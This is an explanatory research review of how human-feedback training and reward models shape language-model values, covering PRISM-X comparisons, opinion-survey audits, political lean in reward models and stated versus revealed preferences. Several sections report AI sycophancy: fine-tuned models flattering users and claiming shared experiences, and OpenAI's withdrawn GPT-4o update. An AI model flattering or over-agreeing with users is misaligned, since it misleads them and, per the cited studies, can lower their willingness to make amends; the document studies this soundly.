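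The gap was widest in the first copies, narrowed until about the fourth, and then stayed roughly the same. By the fourth copy, each model had processed about 64,000 comparisons, less than one full pass through the data. As the two models moved towards each other, the Gemma-based one raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

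The researchers also trained models on subsets of a second dataset, from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap shrank with more data, but the source of the data had little effect. They estimate that offsetting the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have far fewer.

The 100,000 threshold does not apply to all models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap remained after training on the largest subset. A gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

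Much of the base model probably survives because few comparisons set agency against communion, so training does little to change the weights the model started with. If so, a few thousand comparisons between advice that stresses independence and advice that stresses closeness might change the model more than another 100,000 ordinary ones. This is a guess, because the experiments varied the amount and source of the data but not its content in this way.

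One-word answers are also a narrow test of a reward model's values. Annotators hardly ever compare them, so scoring "love" requires extrapolating far from the training data, where inherited leanings may be strongest. A reward model could rank "freedom" above "love" and still score advice about a family quarrel just as annotators would. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in their earlier study when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but that search selected strings only by score, whether or not anyone would write them as replies. Neither study trained a chatbot on the scores to test whether users would notice the difference.

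### How optimisation magnifies a slight preference

The same formula shows how training can exaggerate what annotators chose. Suppose they pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model represents this as a gap of 0.2 in score. If the starting model writes each kind of answer half the time and β is 1, the trained model will write the flattering kind 55% of the time, just as annotators chose it. But if β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by

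exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.4,

and the model writes the flattering kind 88% of the time. No annotator has to like flattery any more than before. Actual training stops short of this ideal solution, so the size of the effect is something to measure.

### Four models compared blind

PRISM-X provides such a measurement. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants, who by then lived in 32 countries, to judge models that had learned from the 2023 ratings. All but some of the prompted versions used Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The participants compared four models:

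- the original Llama model
- a pooled model, which the researchers had trained further on everyone's ratings
- a tailored model, trained on the same ratings but with a short code for each person, so that it could adapt to them
- a prompted model, which had no further training but read a description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or also on their earlier answers and conversations.

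The researchers trained both fine-tuned models with direct preference optimisation, without a separate reward model. Participants didn't know which model was which. They sent the same opening message to all four models and picked their favourite reply, then talked to each one before ranking and rating them. They did this once for each of four kinds of conversation, including one about their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. They named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

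| Model | Share of favourite opening replies | Rating compared with original (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Tailored | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone achieved three quarters of the tailored model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.46 points were statistically significant, but the two models did not differ reliably in how often participants ranked them first. Kirk and colleagues had expected that pooling data from people who want contradictory things would make the model worse for each of them, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that people share more preferences than one might think. They also point out that participants who raised the same subjects as in 2023 may have received somewhat personal answers from the pooled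 model anyway.

Part of the improvement came from longer replies. The fine-tuned models' opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one. As in the 2023 ratings, longer replies did better, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters over the original would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The pooled model's odds were 1.31 times the original's and the tailored model's were 1.46 times, so length might explain most of the pooled model's advantage and over half of the tailored model's. After the researchers adjusted for length, the tailored model kept a significant advantage, while the pooled model's shrank much more.

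They also had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed each trait and how each trait was associated with ratings at a given length. The last column is the product of the two.

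| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Taking a clear position | −0.11 | no reliable association | – |

Kirk and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which people reward in the short term but which may harm them later. The warning is fair, but in these figures specific content contributed more to the fine-tuned models' appeal than the other two traits combined. The changes are also small on a ten-point scale. The association between sycophancy and ratings may partly reflect participants drawing more agreement from models they like. When users became more flattering, models tended to become more flattering in the next turn, and the reverse was also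 true.

Different measures of preference didn't always agree. Participants rated and ranked the same conversation highest, out of four, 68.8% of the time. The model they wrote to first, or most, was their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A developer who treated users' attention as a revealed preference would have learned something quite different from one who asked for ratings.

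Replacing people with AI judges would not have removed the rewards for length and sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile, and these simulated users rewarded both about as much as people did. When GPT-4o judged the actual transcripts, it identified the participant's favourite model only 40.1% of the time. Although the order was random, it ranked the model whose transcript it read first as the best in 33.8% of cases and the one it read last in 15.0%.

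### Whether participants had asked for these traits

Of the participants, 92% still endorsed the statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. This figure may be slightly too high, since people reread their own words before answering. When the researchers let them edit the text, 47% did, changing about 121 characters on average, or roughly a sentence.

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract the wishes from these statements and sorted them into 20 topics and six dimensions, each with two opposite ends. For the group as a whole, the statements don't show a conflict between what participants said they wanted and what the fine-tuned models did to win. There would have been one if the statements had asked for brief, candid and impersonal answers.

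Participants disagreed about length, with some asking for short, direct answers and others for fuller, more conversational ones. They also disagreed about warmth. Some wanted a friendly, human-like model, while others wanted one that was clearly a machine and didn't pretend to be a person. None of the 20 topics was flattery. The closest was honesty, which included being candid and sincere. Unwarranted praise conflicts with that, but participants who asked for honesty may have been thinking of invented facts. If only a few participants mentioned flattery, it would probably not have formed its own topic.

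Some participants probably got behaviour they had asked not to get, such as a person who didn't want a model to pretend to be human but talked to one that claimed shared experiences. PRISM-X links each person's wishes to their ratings, so researchers could test whether people who asked for candour rewarded sycophancy less than others did. Without that comparison, it would be wrong to say that participants' choices contradicted their stated values.

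In the survey at the end of PRISM-X, participants also stated how they want an AI to learn about them by rating six methods from 0 to 100.

| What the AI would learn from | Useful | Leaves me in control | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions I write | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| My ratings of its answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| All my past conversations | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographics | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| My mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 |
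| Facial expressions or eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 |

People clearly preferred methods in which they deliberately tell the AI something. They found past conversations nearly as useful as ratings but were much less comfortable with their use. They liked written instructions most, yet the prompted model, which relied on written descriptions, did worst in the blind comparison. This is only weak evidence against written instructions, because half the prompted versions used only demographics, the models were small, the researchers had not optimised the prompts, and shorter replies explain much of the poor result.

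### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew conflicted more clearly with stated values, although these were the company's own. Its Model Spec already discouraged the sycophancy that the update produced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

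OpenAI says the update did well in its automated tests, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was obvious. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version.

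Unlike comparisons, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal that OpenAI had added can't show which of two answers a user would have chosen. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up hasn't seen a franker one. The test with real users did include side-by-side comparisons, but it didn't reveal the problem either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

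The episode is weak evidence about how much user feedback contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and has not published a test with the feedback signal removed. PRISM-X is better evidence on that point because its pooled model differed from the original only in being trained on people's ratings.

### How people rate flattering answers and how the answers affect them

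Experiments that control how much a model agrees with its user can separate the appeal of flattery from the appeal of other changes in a new model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

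On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also rated their own behaviour about one point more in the right, and their willingness to apologise or make amends 0.49 points lower. An experiment in which 804 people read a single AI response to an imaginary conflict found the same pattern.

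The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other version had instructions to treat people's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed agreement. But ordinary models do lean towards agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

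Participants also described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who wants an impartial opinion can mistake agreement for impartiality and rate the flattering answer highly. An annotator who wants information can likewise mistake padding for it. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour agreement even if everyone who gave them valued objectivity.

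*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison between an agreeable model, a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and one that challenged the user. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal problem, talked briefly to all three models without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the agreeable model 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

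Those who chose it mostly said it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to call its advice objective. So when people could compare the styles directly, at least some seem to have known what they were choosing.

Ibrahim and colleagues see a gap between this and what people say they want from AI. In a separate survey of 228 people, those who imagined talking to someone close to them rated emotional support much higher in importance (by 0.77 standard deviations) than those who imagined talking to an AI. Both groups rated practical information equally important. But people can want less emotional support from a chatbot than from someone close to them and still want some. The two studies also had different participants, so the results don't show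 anyone choosing against their own stated priorities.

The researchers also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of the models. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. After each conversation, people with the agreeable model reported feeling more understood and better helped than those with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with other people and felt equally understood by them.

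A developer who collected ratings only at the end of each conversation would have seen the agreeable model rated higher throughout and missed the difference in social satisfaction. That difference is small, though, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure rather than a main test. A control group that talked to no AI answered only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones that covered social satisfaction, so the experiment can't show whether the agreeable model made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more so.

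## Audits that compare models with surveyed populations

Experiments on flattery show what people reward, but not whose views a trained model ends up closest to. To investigate that, researchers usually ask a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of a population. The comparison requires two opinion distributions, the share of people who give each answer and the probability the model assigns to it.

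### How the comparison works

Suppose a pollster asks people how much they trust scientists. In the population, 30% answer "a great deal", 40% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A researcher gives a language model the same question with the answers labelled A to D and records the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next word. The researcher then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the model's opinion distribution.

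The Wasserstein distance, W, measures how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. The alignment score is

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)],

where N is the number of answers and N − 1 is the largest possible distance. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. If the model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", 30% must move up one step, 20% down one step and 10% down two. That makes W = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7/3, or 0.77.

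When the answers have no natural order, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. It also runs from 0 to 1, and the score is one minus the distance. The two measures give quite different numbers for the same answers:

| Model's answers | Score from Wasserstein distance | Score from Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.77 | 0.37 |
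| Spread evenly over all four | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Always "not at all" | 0.37 | 0.13 |

A model that answers at random therefore scores higher here than one that always gives the population's most popular answer. A high score may only mean that the model spreads its probability widely across the possible answers.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced this kind of audit in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, with answers for 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the US population as a whole than any model did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

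The table shows some of the scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while the tuned model's were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. But the tuned model's answers were further from every group's answers than the base model's were, even for very liberal people. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most popular answers instead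 of the full distribution, it matched liberals and moderates closely.

The drop in scores therefore reflects changes in both which answers the model favours and how strongly it favours them. OpenAI's ada, its smallest base model at the time, scored highest for every ideological and income group. This probably doesn't mean that ada represented Americans best, because a weak model that spreads its probability widely would do well on this measure.

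Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the annotators OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. Hardly any of those annotators were over 65, and all nine models matched that age group poorly. The researchers don't treat the resemblance as proof, because OpenAI's production data is not public. AI21's feedback-tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning on feedback doesn't always cause the shift.

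*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare one Anthropic model's answers with those of people in each country. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

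Even the closest countries could be far from the model on a given question. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer. Telling the model to answer as a Russian brought its answers closer to Russians' overall, but it sometimes relied on stereotypes. For example, it gave a probability of 74% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians had chosen. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers resemble those of people in the countries where those languages are spoken.

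Durmus and colleagues suggest that the mostly English training text and the North American annotators explain the pattern. However, they found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which is some evidence against the annotators as the main cause, at least for this model.

### What audits of newer models find

Feedback-tuned models still tend to give answers that are too uniform. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, put 59 questions from a 2019 Pew poll on economic issues to three recent open base models and their tuned versions. The models answered as survey participants in their own words, and another language model matched their answers to Pew's options. The researchers also asked the models to predict what share of people would choose each option. They did this for the general public and for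 six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants.

The table converts their average Wasserstein distances into alignment scores.

| Model | Answering as participants | Predicting the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.79 | 0.88 |
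| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Answers spread evenly | 0.81 | 0.81 |

When the tuned models answered as participants, they did no better than an even spread of answers, and two did worse. Yet the larger tuned models predicted public opinion better than their base versions did. Tuning evidently did not erase what the models had learned about people's opinions. A low score on OpinionQA shows that a model's own answers don't resemble the public's, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about the public.

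The tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not check whether this holds for the strongest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed daily predictions of public opinion from nine model configurations during the 2024 US presidential election. All nine overestimated how favourably the public viewed Kamala Harris, by 10–40% compared with major polls. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, at 5–10%. Internet access did not correct the errors.

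An audit of default answers also misses the other positions a model will express. *POW* (2025) measured the range of political positions that 27 models would express and found that it covered between 1% and 67% of the possible positions, depending on the model. Later models from most developers had default positions further left and more liberal than earlier ones, but many would also express a wider range of views.

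### Giving the survey to a reward model

A language model's answers reflect its base model, its tuning and its instructions all at once. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, therefore audited reward models directly. Yang showed each reward model a question with one answer at a time, recorded the score r for each answer c, and turned the scores into a distribution with the softmax function:

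P(c) = exp(r(c)) / Σ exp(r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more, it is the standard extension, and gives the share of annotators who would pick each answer if the reward model had learned their choices correctly.

Yang tested seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. On PRISM, the overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on the Jensen-Shannon measure and depended much more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On 493 questions from OpinionQA, however, the seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low.

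The order was more stable for some characteristics than others. The rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for levels of education. The finding about less educated people therefore depends on an order that varied a good deal between models. On PRISM, the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 across characteristics.

The two datasets also measure different things. OpinionQA records what people told a pollster, while the PRISM conversations record how participants rated replies to prompts they wrote themselves. A group's PRISM score therefore depends on what its members asked about as well as what they liked. A reward model could match one dataset well and the other badly without any inconsistency.

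### How the scale of the scores affects the match

Suppose a reward model gives the four answers about trusting scientists scores of 1.10, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The softmax turns these into 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, which matches the population exactly. A reward model whose scores are ten times as large ranks the answers identically, but the softmax puts 95% on "a fair amount". The alignment score falls to 0.78 on the Wasserstein measure and about 0.45 on the Jensen-Shannon measure. If the scores are a tenth of the original ones, the softmax gives a nearly even spread, and the alignment scores are 0.88 and 0.82 respectively.

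All three reward models could train the same language model, because multiplying every score by ten has no effect in the reinforcement learning formula if the developer also multiplies the penalty β by ten. The differences in alignment would then reflect the units of the scores rather than any difference in values.

Real reward models use very different units. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) changed the gender of the pronoun in sentences about various occupations. The average absolute change in score was 0.002 points for one reward model and 27 for another. They therefore compared models by how often one version outscored the other, which doesn't depend on the units.

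Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a score gap of 1 between two responses should mean that people choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. But developers train reward models in different ways, and some of the models are overconfident. Some of the range from 0.73 to 0.93 may reflect differences in how widely the models space their scores. An auditor could correct for this by rescaling each model's scores to fit human choices left out of its training data.

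Yang puts more weight on the order of the groups because reward models with the same rankings, Yang argues, produce the same language model. That goes too far, since training also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Scale can affect the order of the groups too. Suppose group A is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and 80% of group B say yes. A reward model with closely spaced scores that gives yes 55% leans the same way as group B, but is 5 points from group A and 25 from group B.

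Reward models with flat distributions would all rank groups with mixed opinions first, even if the models favoured different answers. The order could therefore be stable without any shared values, which could also explain why people with extreme views ranked low. It might also explain why Yang's reward models and OpinionQA's base models were both relatively close to people on low incomes. Ranking the groups by how closely their answers match an even spread would test this. If that gave much the same order, the correlation of 0.67 would be weak evidence of what the reward models favour.

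### Political lean in reward models

Researchers can compare a reward model's scores for two opposing statements directly, without a softmax. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

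UltraRM, one of the three, is also among Yang's seven. Its preference for left-leaning statements is compatible with Yang's finding about Southerners and less educated people. Those groups contain many people who are not conservative, and many of Pew's questions have little to do with party politics. Fulay and colleagues also measured which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Yang measured how closely a distribution of scores resembled a distribution of opinions. A reward model can score the left-leaning statement slightly higher in most pairs and still produce a flat distribution that resembles that of a politically mixed group.

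The lean varied by topic. In the researchers' regression, right-leaning statements scored 1.37 points lower than left-leaning ones on climate change and 0.48 points lower on the death penalty, but 0.13 points higher on taxation. These figures pool raw scores from the three models, so the model with the widest scale affects them most.

The lean also need not come from annotators' politics. Fulay and colleagues trained 12 reward models purely to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of base model and four sets of facts, after removing the small amount of political content they found in the data. Eleven of the 12 still scored left-leaning statements higher. Word patterns explained the result for only one of the four datasets. The base model may have contributed, and GPT-3.5 may have written better statements for one side than for the other, but the researchers did not establish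 the cause.

This complicates OpinionQA's account of tuned models. Liberal annotators could explain a shift towards liberal opinions after training on human feedback, but so could training a model to prefer accurate answers, if that happens to favour left-leaning statements.

An average that looks neutral can also hide opposite leanings. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that in 49% of comparisons, Skywork, a leading reward model, preferred a sentence that contradicted a stereotype to one that repeated it. The figure was 36% for gender and 42% for professions, but 57% for race and 60% for religion.

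### How much depends on the question format

Most users don't ask a chatbot to pick A, B, C or D. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters with the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 political statements and has no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models used prompts meant to force a choice.

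When Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to choose an option. The most compliant model chose one for 76% of the statements, and several GPT models never did. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't choose an option, 95% stressed that the model had no personal opinions, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore rules out an answer that the model might well give to a user.

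Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Across ten versions of the question, one of which might ask for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 14. Rewording could move each model's position on the test's political map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

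The researchers then asked the two models to take a clear stance in a longer piece of writing, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but disagreed in their own words, and the reverse never happened. At least one of the formats must therefore push models towards agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the statement's content.

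These models are from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may be steadier. Both also stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the map however the researchers worded the multiple-choice question. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly because earlier research had found the same direction of bias across different questionnaires. That is a reasonable defence of claims about a model's general direction, but it gives less support to an alignment score, which depends on the exact probability of each answer.

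Yang studied reward models partly because they can't refuse to answer. But bare survey answers, like the one-word answers in the tests of base-model leanings, are unlike the responses annotators normally compare. Yang tested different formats on one survey question and found the rankings stable. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that format had much larger effects on other tasks. One reward model preferred the morally acceptable action in 39% of pairs under their usual format, and in 99.6% when the prompt explained the task.

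In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the questions more realistic. They generated 520 responses to messages people had sent to chatbots, advice columns and online forums. About 46 people rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts and completed a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers kept the responses whose ratings correlated with a value. By this measure, 44 language models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lower on tradition, power and achievement.

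Their method relies on what people who hold a value endorse, instead of what a labeller thinks expresses it. When they tested samples from two older datasets this way, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their original labels. Some of the new items may also be unreliable. Testing ten values against 520 responses produced 5,200 correlations, of which about 220 would pass the researchers' threshold by chance if none were real. They found 549, so up to two in five of those could be accidental.

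### Models' stated priorities and their choices

Annotators' stated priorities predict their choices poorly, and the same may be true of language models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, with pairs drawn from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. It then had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, and used each set of answers to rank the values.

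The correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on whether the models could give a neutral answer:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much higher for most models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

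Letting the largest Llama 3.1 model give neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this filters out weak preferences, leaving only those strong enough to show up in the dilemmas. Without a neutral option, the model would have to rank options even when it was indifferent between them.

The low correlations in the last row don't show that models act against their stated values. The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings, and some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma. Even on the abstract questions, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 pairs are left to rank all 16 values, and a correlation based on so few choices is mostly noise.

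The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and Claude models became less consistent. The dilemmas are hypothetical choices between two written actions, so they may not predict what a model does when it can act. But the results are a good reason not to treat a model's answers to abstract questions as a summary of its behaviour.

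### What a mismatch can mean

Surveys record what people say, while reward models learn from what annotators choose, so a reward model that perfectly reproduced every annotator's choices could still fail to match a survey. The annotators might hold different opinions from the surveyed population, or hold the same opinions but choose responses for other reasons, such as length. The reward model might also score bare survey answers oddly, even if it learned the annotators' choices well. The base model's leanings could add a further difference.

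Most opinion surveys don't ask what people want from an AI system. Someone who supports the death penalty may want a chatbot to explain both sides. If annotators consistently reward balanced answers, an audit that forces the model to agree or disagree can't detect that the model has learned this preference.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to measure opinions and choices on the same issue. They could ask a national sample and a group of annotators a survey question, such as whether the government should regulate a new technology more strictly. Both groups would also choose between two responses to a user who had asked about the issue, one supporting stricter rules and one opposing them, with the same length, accuracy and tone. The researchers would train a reward model on the annotators' choices in other comparisons, then use it to score both the responses and the survey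 answers.

The results might look like this hypothetical example:

| Measurement | Share for stricter rules | Change from the row above | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sample, in the survey | 50% | – | – |
| Annotators, in the survey | 60% | +10 | Who annotated |
| Annotators, choosing between responses | 45% | −15 | The gap between saying and choosing |
| Reward model, scoring the same responses | 47% | +2 | Training, including pooling and the base model |
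| Reward model, scoring the survey answers | 51% | +4 | The form of the question |

An ordinary audit compares only the first and last rows. It would report an almost perfect match, although the annotators' opinions differed from the public's by 10 points and their choices differed from their own opinions by 15. These differences happen to cancel here, but with other numbers they would add up, and auditors might blame the choice of annotators for a gap that came mostly from the question format. Auditors have to compare the shares directly, because alignment scores don't show the direction of each difference.

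If the national sample's choices also fell 15 points below its survey answers, hiring more representative annotators would not close that gap. Training the reward model from two different base models would show how much of the +2 came from the base model. Repeating some comparisons would show how much of each change was noise, and using several prompts per issue would reduce the effect of one badly matched pair of responses.

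Existing studies make parts of this comparison. PRISM links people's survey answers to their ratings, but its survey covered the qualities they wanted in a model, not their opinions on public issues. Han and colleagues collected a values questionnaire and ratings from the same people, but asked whether a response resembled their own thoughts, not whether they wanted a chatbot to give it. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, come closest on choices, because they compared what models write with what national samples chose. They didn't use survey answers in that comparison, so it can't show how far people's choices differ from the opinions the same people would give a pollster.

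The second row of the table is the easiest missing data to collect. A developer that already pays annotators could ask them a few dozen of Pew's questions to check whether their opinions differ from the public's before looking for other explanations.

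## Whether choices or statements should count, and how to combine them

A developer who ran those comparisons would know how far annotators' choices depart from their opinions, but would still have to decide which the model should follow. If people say in a survey that they want frank answers and then reward flattering ones, more data of either kind won't make that decision easier. It depends on what each kind of evidence is good for and why the developer asked those people.

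### What choices convey better than words

The main argument for choices is that someone who can't explain what makes a letter of condolence good can often still pick the better of two. Choices also concern specific text, whereas a word like "helpful" in a statement means different things to different people.

*Should I State or Should I Show?*, the experiment on risky decisions, measured this advantage. Its 267 participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and could consult their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. For each person, the researchers had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predict the new choices from the first 13 choices and another copy predict them from the instructions. Participants had good reason to write clearly, because their bonus could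 depend on a lottery an agent picked for them.

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is only three points, less than half a question out of 13. But an agent with no information already got 65% right, so choices improved on that by nine points and instructions by six. The third row suggests that written instructions can convey nearly everything the choices do, but that people have trouble writing them. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

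Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When the researchers asked participants to choose one of the two agents to decide for them, 44% of those whose agents differed in accuracy picked the less accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Letting each person decide whether an AI should learn from their instructions or their choices would therefore help little, unless they could first see how well each had worked.

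### From lotteries to contested values

The experiment counts an agent as right when it predicts the person's later choices. That is a fair test of communication, but it can't show that an AI ought to follow choices, because it assumes that choices are the correct answer.

The assumption matters most for people whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so by the standard theory of rational choice the preference shouldn't reverse. Participants who showed none of the four reversals the researchers looked for did about equally well with choices and instructions. For those who showed all four, the advantage of choices was about six points larger.

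The researchers suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. The reversals could also be mistakes that the written instructions leave out. An agent that reproduces a person's mistakes will score well in this experiment, but the person might prefer the agent that follows the instructions. The researchers leave such cases to future research and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices differ.

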